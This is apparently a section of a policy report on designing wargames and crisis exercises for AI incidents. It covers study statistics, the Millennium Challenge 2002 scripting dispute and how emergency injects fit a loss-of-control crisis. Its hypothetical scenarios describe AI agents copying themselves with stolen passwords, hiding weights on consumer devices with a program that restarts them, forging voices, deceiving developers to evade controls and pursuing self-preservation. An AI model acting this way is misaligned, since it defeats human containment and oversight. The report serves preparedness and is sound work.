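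Only China's attitude had a significant effect on the human teams. The study could have missed smaller effects of the AI weapon's accuracy or of training, because it had only 48 teams. With 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a study can reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more in how often teams choose an action. The result therefore doesn't show that officials don't care how accurate an AI weapon is.

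The teams' responses to the script still reflected their own dispositions. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% did so in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm things down. Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the game, but those results are now mainly of historical interest. The models' simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

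A player's written goal may matter as much as any event. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when the designers explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't identify the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether players have a set goal and whether they choose moves from a menu.

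Loss-of-control exercises often assign the AI player a goal by card or dice roll, so their results may also reflect the designer's assumptions rather than the players' judgement. If the card tells the AI to preserve itself at any cost, the organisers should expect an escape attempt.

RAND faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when one of its divisions studied nuclear crises with mathematical models and another relied on human judgement. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) traces this divide, and Lamparth and colleagues cite its finding that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. A policymaker who saw only one division's games could have mistaken an effect of its method for a fact about nuclear crises.

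Identical injects are also less useful once an opponent can respond. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave the same scenario and injects to a team of people and to GPT-4, while a human China team responded to each separately. The China team backed down against the people but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when it played GPT-4. The people had been more aggressive than GPT-4, which may have deterred the China team. But the China players had also heard some of the other human team's discussions, and the game was run only once. After the first turn, the people and GPT-4 faced different crises, so giving them the same injects could no longer show which decisions had made the difference.

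### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over scripting comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military experiment that ran from 24 July to 15 August that year. It combined computer simulation with live forces and involved 13,500 personnel. The scenario was set in 2007 and tested new concepts for defeating an enemy quickly. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper of the Marine Corps commanded the opposing Red side against the American Blue side.

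Van Riper gives his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024 (National Security Archive, *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*, 2024). Red expected an invasion and struck first, with missiles and a combined air and sea attack on the Blue fleet. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they calculated the losses from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

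Red also asked for two events on the master scenario events list, in which terrorists would shoot down an American transport aircraft and a tanker. The controllers refused both. They said they refused the transport event because the computer processing Blue's deployment was short of memory and nobody could stop or change the run.

From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's staff. When Blue couldn't gather enough strength to attack four defended islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the controllers had designed most of these later encounters to produce the result they wanted, and doubted that any scripted event could be used to assess the concepts.

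General William Kernan, who headed the command responsible, gave a rival account at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but said the simulation had put the fleet within easy reach of Red. It copied the positions of the live ships, which had to use training lanes close to the American coast. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because those defences kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan thought Van Riper saw the event as an exercise, whereas it was an experiment with objectives to meet in a fixed time. He regretted using the phrase "free play" and denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand.

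Van Riper and Kernan give different reasons for the decision not to let Red use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. Van Riper says the director first told him that this didn't fit his character's personality, and that a later request failed because Blue's response would have required a higher security classification. Kernan said the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops couldn't wait for contamination to clear.

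Kernan's explanation of the fleet's position is a good reason to distrust the first result, but a weaker reason to replace it with a loss of four ships, because the organisers could have moved the simulated fleet out to sea and run the attack again. Some of the modelling problems may also have mattered less than he suggested. After learning that the simulated ships couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, an expert removed all those hits and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, though this doesn't address the fleet's position.

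The charge of rigging has problems too. Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which would be odd if the command had fixed the outcome to approve them all. But the organisation was bound to attract suspicion because, according to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, the staff who developed the concepts also oversaw both sides and the controllers, and could overrule an embarrassing result.

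I think a scripted raid can test whether a staff can plan one at short notice, which Kernan said was the aim of one forced event, but not whether the raid would defeat an enemy who was free to move. Van Riper's doubt about scripted events is right about whether the raid would succeed, but too broad if it also covers the staff's planning. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless called the experiment the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date.

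The organisers of an AI exercise may face the same pressure if players contain the agent in ten minutes and a minister is due to join for the second half. They can bring the agent back, but they should first record that the players contained it and tell the players that a new scenario is starting.

### What four runs can show

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted faster ways to attribute attacks. If we ignore that the designers had hidden the attacker and treat the groups as a random sample, the chance that all four respond this way is p⁴, where p is the share of all similar groups that would. This chance is 5% when p is about 47%, the fourth root of 0.05, so 47% is the one-sided 95% lower bound for p. The unanimous result is therefore compatible with a response that only about half of all similar groups would give.

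| Runs, all with the same response | Lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

By the same arithmetic, if none of the four groups had mentioned a secure way to communicate, up to 53% of similar groups might still have thought of it.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and comparable. RAND's four groups played slightly different versions, so their runs may not be fully comparable. Runs are also not independent if players have heard about an earlier session from a colleague.

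Counting players instead of groups doesn't solve the problem. The 50 people in Robot Insurgency talked to one another, and one persuasive former official could have swayed everyone at a table. If m is the number of people in a group and r is the correlation between their answers, n players provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With an average of 12.5 people per group and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, 50 players are equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

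Running an exercise more times reduces the effect of luck but not the designer's influence. If we count the safety delays that teams turned down in Intelligence Rising as 40 independent refusals, the true acceptance rate is probably below about 7%, but that estimate applies only under rules that reward finishing first. League and Dawson make the same point about repeated runs of one AI model, comparing them to weighing a steak over and over with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

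### A study that would settle more

Researchers could test the critics' objection directly by randomly varying how one event works across groups. The AI company whose agent switched off a customer's security logging would be a suitable case. All groups would play the same exercise for the first 30 minutes. Software would then assign each group to one of three versions of the next event, so that the facilitator couldn't treat them differently beforehand.

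| Version | What happens at minute 30 |
|---|---|
| Scripted | A journalist calls about the incident, whatever the company has done |
| Conditional | The journalist calls if the company hasn't warned its other customers. If it has, a customer reports that the journalist dropped the story after hearing about the warning |
| No event | Nobody calls |

At minute 60, every company learns of a similar fault at a new customer. Observers record whether each company warns the others within 15 minutes, using a definition of "warn" that the researchers wrote before the first run.

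The first half hour shows how many companies give a warning unprompted. Under the conditional rule, it also shows how often the players' own choices would lead to the journalist's call, which can't be learned from a scripted call. Comparing the scripted version with one that has no event then shows how the call affects later decisions.

The most interesting comparison is between companies that gave an early warning. In the scripted version they get the hostile call anyway and may conclude that openness is pointless, while in the conditional version they see that it helped. If critics are right that fixed events distort judgement, fewer of these companies should give a second warning in the scripted version. If the two versions produce similar results, designers can keep the simpler script with less worry. Companies that stayed silent get the same call in both versions, so the size of any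 difference between them at minute 60 shows how much results vary by chance.

The study would need about 39 early-warning companies in each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 80% in second warnings. If half of all companies give an early warning, that means 78 groups per version and 234 in total, or 936 people in groups of four. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about ten times as many.

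That is too many for exercises with senior officials, but Masaryk's platform could reach that many trainees in about two years at its recent pace. Funding such work has some support, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to invest in experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk. Students would be adequate for a first study, because it would test whether the form of an event changes how people play. A smaller study with officials could then use the version that distorted the students' decisions least.

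## Whether emergency-exercise injects fit an AI crisis

Emergency managers developed injects and expected actions for hazards such as floods and power cuts, and anyone who uses these tools for an AI crisis also takes on some of the assumptions behind them. Event 7, the phone call about the Eastfield substation, depends on five: the planners know what a power cut does, the county has a plan for one, everybody agrees that ringing the fuel supplier is the right response, the duty manager is clearly in charge, and ordering a tanker doesn't change how the power cut unfolds.

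All five are weaker in a loss-of-control crisis, though not equally.

### What planners know and who is in charge

The incidents of 2026 fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, so planners still have no real case to learn from. They also lack a shared definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared published definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and on whether anyone can regain control afterwards. Definitions from other industries didn't help, because in cybersecurity the phrase can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the car industry it can mean a skid that takes the driver off course. An exercise designer can define the term in the briefing, but officials in a real crisis would have no such definition to work from.

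Plans for AI incidents are less scarce than they were. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). However, listing these incidents doesn't provide a procedure for handling them. Hengesbaugh (2026) observed in *Thought for the week* in October that not many organisations had updated their crisis plans for AI incidents.

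People are less likely to agree on the right response to an AI crisis than to a power cut. The groups in Robot Insurgency wanted three incompatible responses, depending on whom they blamed. Mistakes also do more harm. A manager who orders fuel too early in a power cut wastes a tanker delivery, but shutting down a region's networks to stop an AI system could do more damage than the system would have done.

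It may also be unclear who should receive the inject. The UK government assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in its National Security Risk Assessment. Its reply to the country's COVID-19 Inquiry gives the example of a national power outage, for which the energy department leads. For loss of control, the science department is the obvious candidate, because its AI risk register includes such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament). But another member of the government, asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across departments, described research programmes and named neither a plan nor a lead department (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

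Even the right department might lack the legal powers to act. According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. A British exercise should therefore tell players which legal powers they have, or they may spend the session giving orders that companies don't have to follow.

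### Three cabinets and no threshold

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France ran into several of these problems in exercises organised by RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026.

The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 1, the government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2, a competing model appeared with the same capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer then achieved little, because criminals had an alternative.

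Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. Cyberattacks happen every day, and it isn't obvious at what pace or scale they stop being routine. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar gap a year earlier, with no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both reports, so the findings aren't fully independent, although officials in the exercises had to deal with the gap themselves.

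A designer who wants to test the response could put a threshold for a crisis in the briefing, modelled on European financial regulation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the regulation's measures of a major computer incident include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or reaches two or more EU countries. If the designer wants to explore how officials recognise a crisis, it is better to leave the threshold out and treat their argument over whether they face one as a result of the exercise.

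FlowGPT was a misuse scenario in which people chose the targets and the model did what they asked, so the exercises can't show how a cabinet would handle an AI system with aims of its own. Some of the difficulties would probably also arise in a loss-of-control crisis. The officials couldn't assess the model independently and relied on its developer, which had reasons to play down the risk. They also had to consider acting against a company that their government had presented as a national asset. The open-weight rival resembles an escaped system in that no single owner can switch it off.

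### When the hazard reacts

The biggest problem with a fixed list of events is the assumption that the hazard won't react to the responders. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that don't learn, adapt or develop new capabilities. AI systems may do all three.

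Whether a fixed sequence of injects fits depends on the kind of incident. In an accidental one, such as trading systems that set each other off, nothing is working against the players, so a fixed sequence is fine. The whole event might last four minutes, though, in which case the inject would be a report of what has already happened, and the players would decide when to switch the systems back on.

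With an adversarial system, a fixed sequence can quickly stop making sense. Suppose the inject list has an agent use a stolen password to copy itself to a cloud provider at minute 40. At minute 25, the players email all staff and tell them to change their passwords by minute 35. The list has no inject for what should happen next. If the agent can read company email, it should copy itself straight away. Otherwise, it will try the old password at minute 40, fail and leave a trace.

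The designer therefore has to decide what the agent can observe, as well as what it wants and what it can do. A staff member can then play the agent using only that information, and players who take the precaution of discussing the response by telephone gain a real advantage. Without this rule, the person playing the agent may unintentionally act on anything they hear in the room.

Gruetzemacher describes a more patient adversary, an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices before people contain it and leaves a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing emergency measures, the program restarts the AI. The players would trigger an inject based on this scenario by publicly announcing that the danger had passed, so it would have no scheduled time.

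### What pandemic and cyber exercises already do

Emergency planners have dealt with uncertain hazards and clever opponents for years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on pandemic preparedness, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism because experts in those fields prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. Loss of control is one of the paper's three scenarios.

In the World Health Organization's Exercise Polaris in April 2025, more than 15 countries responded to an unfamiliar hazard, a fictional virus. No participant could have had a plan written for it, but they did have methods that work against many viruses, such as testing, isolating patients and tracing their contacts. An expected action can come from a general method like these even if the threat is new.

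In 2016, the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and four years later it faced a coronavirus. The COVID-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and the government accepts that it was not as prepared as it should have been. Designers of AI exercises could make the same mistake if they only rehearse an agent escaping from a laboratory, which would leave participants unprepared for other kinds of AI crisis.

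The best comparison for an opponent that adapts is Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Teams defend computer networks against live attackers, who can look for another way in when a team closes the first. Organisers can't list every correct step, but they can score whether essential services keep running. Organisers of an AI exercise could likewise score whether a hospital stayed open, however the players managed it.

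Designers of cyber exercises have a much better record of their opponents. Ma and Ummettala (2026) urge NATO to keep building Ukraine's experience of coordinated cyber and information campaigns into its exercises. Designers of AI exercises have some months of mostly small incidents, and a future system might behave quite differently. Health and cyber exercises can also usually rely on a ministry or agency whose job is to respond. The reply is convincing about unfamiliar and adaptive hazards, but it doesn't address emergencies that have no lead agency.

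### Which parts of the method survive

Most of the practical methods from emergency exercises still work for an AI crisis, since players in any exercise need to receive messages in a sensible order and observers need to write down what happens.

| Part of the method | Use in a loss-of-control exercise |
|---|---|
| Timing | Keep it. Report very fast events after they have finished |
| Delivery | Keep the named sender and channel. Decide whether the AI could read or forge the message |
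| Recording | Keep it. Also note what players believed when they acted, and which channel they used |
| Expected actions | Use one where a plan or law supplies it. Elsewhere, record the decision and the reasons for it |
| Fixed sequences | Keep them for events that neither the players nor the AI can influence. Make the rest conditional |

The release of the open-weight rival in the FlowGPT exercises can stay fixed, because a cabinet has little influence over when a competitor releases a model. But an agent's next move should change if the players have just cut off the server it needs.

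AI crisis exercises should have a separate rule for forged messages. In a power-cut exercise, players can assume that a call from the control room is genuine. If the AI in the scenario can imitate voices, a careful player may want to hang up and call back, and the exercise staff need to be ready to answer. The facilitator should also have a way of speaking that players know is outside the fiction, or players may mistake a real emergency, such as a fire alarm, for part of the exercise.

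### Where expected actions can come from

Gruetzemacher's framework is a useful source because it matches the response to the kind of incident and to how severe it is. It has three classes, which depend on how much infrastructure people must restrict to contain the AI:

| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
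| 1: significant restrictions | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

Under the framework, responders should also eliminate the threat before they relax the measures that contain it, because otherwise they return to where they started. An observer can easily check whether players did this.

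Choosing the class of containment is harder. Gruetzemacher suggests that each class becomes justified when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the containment would cause. If players applied this only to damage already done, they would often act too late. For example, if a regional network shutdown would cost $1 billion and an agent had caused $10 million of damage, doubling every day, the players would wait almost a week before ordering the shutdown.

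They would do better to compare the cost with the damage they expect to prevent. If a shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage from an agent that really is spreading, it is worth ordering when the chance that the agent is spreading exceeds 5%. One group might put that chance at 2% and keep the networks running, while another puts it at 20% and shuts them down, and both would have followed the rule. The expected action is therefore to state an estimate and act consistently with it. Observers can assess this without deciding which group was right.

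Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and accepts that the boundaries between classes are unclear. Players therefore get little help working out what kind of incident they are in, which is the first thing they will ask. The framework is also a research proposal, so organisers shouldn't mark officials down for departing from it unless they have adopted it as the plan for the exercise.

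Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) names three levels of severity, based on 12 scenarios from a review of 130 works. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. In response to an inject, players could classify the incident and say what evidence would move it up a level.

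Much of the playbook's advice concerns prevention, such as giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. This advice could still supply an expected action early in a crisis, when a player learns that a suspect agent has unneeded access to the payroll system. Apollo Research also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, and exercise designers would benefit from having such plans.

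The American guidance is closer to a plan an organisation could follow during an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. They tell organisations to keep evidence, shut down undesired activity, strengthen containment before restarting, and notify the affected parties and the government. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. In an exercise, the AI company's players could work from the ten practices, but the hospital's players would need other guidance.

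Legal duties can be the firmest source of expected actions, since players can't dismiss them as somebody's opinion. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Small changes to an inject can decide whether a duty applies. The table follows the reading of SB 53 and the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues:

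| What the company's players learn | Reportable under SB 53? | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has copied the model's weights to an outside server, with no known harm | No | No |
| The copy has disrupted a water company and seriously injured two people | Yes | Yes |
| An agent has deceived the developer to get round its controls, and nobody is hurt | Possibly | No |

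The answer in the last row is "possibly" because SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have a wider commitment covering serious security breaches in which a model copies out its own weights.

The top row is the most useful for an exercise. Most people would want to know that a model's weights had left the developer's systems, but it's possible that neither law requires a report until someone is harmed. Gomez and colleagues argue that such events should trigger escalation immediately, because the developer can detect the weights leaving but not what happens elsewhere. Observers should record early reports separately from compliance, since they go beyond what the law requires.

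In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed allowing emergency shutdowns, but the proposals left the triggers undefined and none was yet law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. An exercise could ask officials to draft a trigger and then give them an incident that falls just below it.

### One inject with an answer and one without

Both these injects belong to a fictional crisis in which an American company's agent has copied itself to other networks and the company has stopped the original.

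| Field | Restart request | Foreign data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's head of training | The foreign minister of a friendly country |
| Recipient | The company's head of incident response | The US national security adviser |
| Text | "We've closed the connection it used. If we don't restart tonight, we lose the week's run. Can you sign it off?" | "Your agent is in a building that also holds our hospitals' records. We won't switch it off without proof, and we'd treat outside interference as an attack." |
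| Expected action | Refuse until staff have checked for other routes and copies, tested the monitoring and saved the logs | None |
| Observers record | Whether the refusal comes before or after the checks, and who tries to overrule it | What proof players offer, who claims the authority to decide, and what they plan to do if the minister still refuses |

The first expected action comes from the American guidance on verifying containment before a restart and Gruetzemacher's rule about eliminating the threat first. A head of incident response who signs the form because the known connection is closed has made a clear mistake, and the organisers can tell them so.

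No plan contains an answer for the foreign minister. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system across borders would require either cooperation or a breach of another country's sovereignty, but doesn't say how to choose between them. Chatham House suggests that a United Nations office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, but none exist yet for players to use. Sharing intelligence, waiting a day or cutting off the building's connections could each be reasonable.

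A designer who leaves the expected action blank still has to prepare the conversation. The person playing the minister needs to know whether the agent is actually in the building, how long the hospitals could manage without their records, and what proof would be enough. If the minister will accept activity logs but not a verbal assurance, the designer should write that into the ground truth before play begins, so that players who offer the logs succeed because of what they offered and not because the session is running late.
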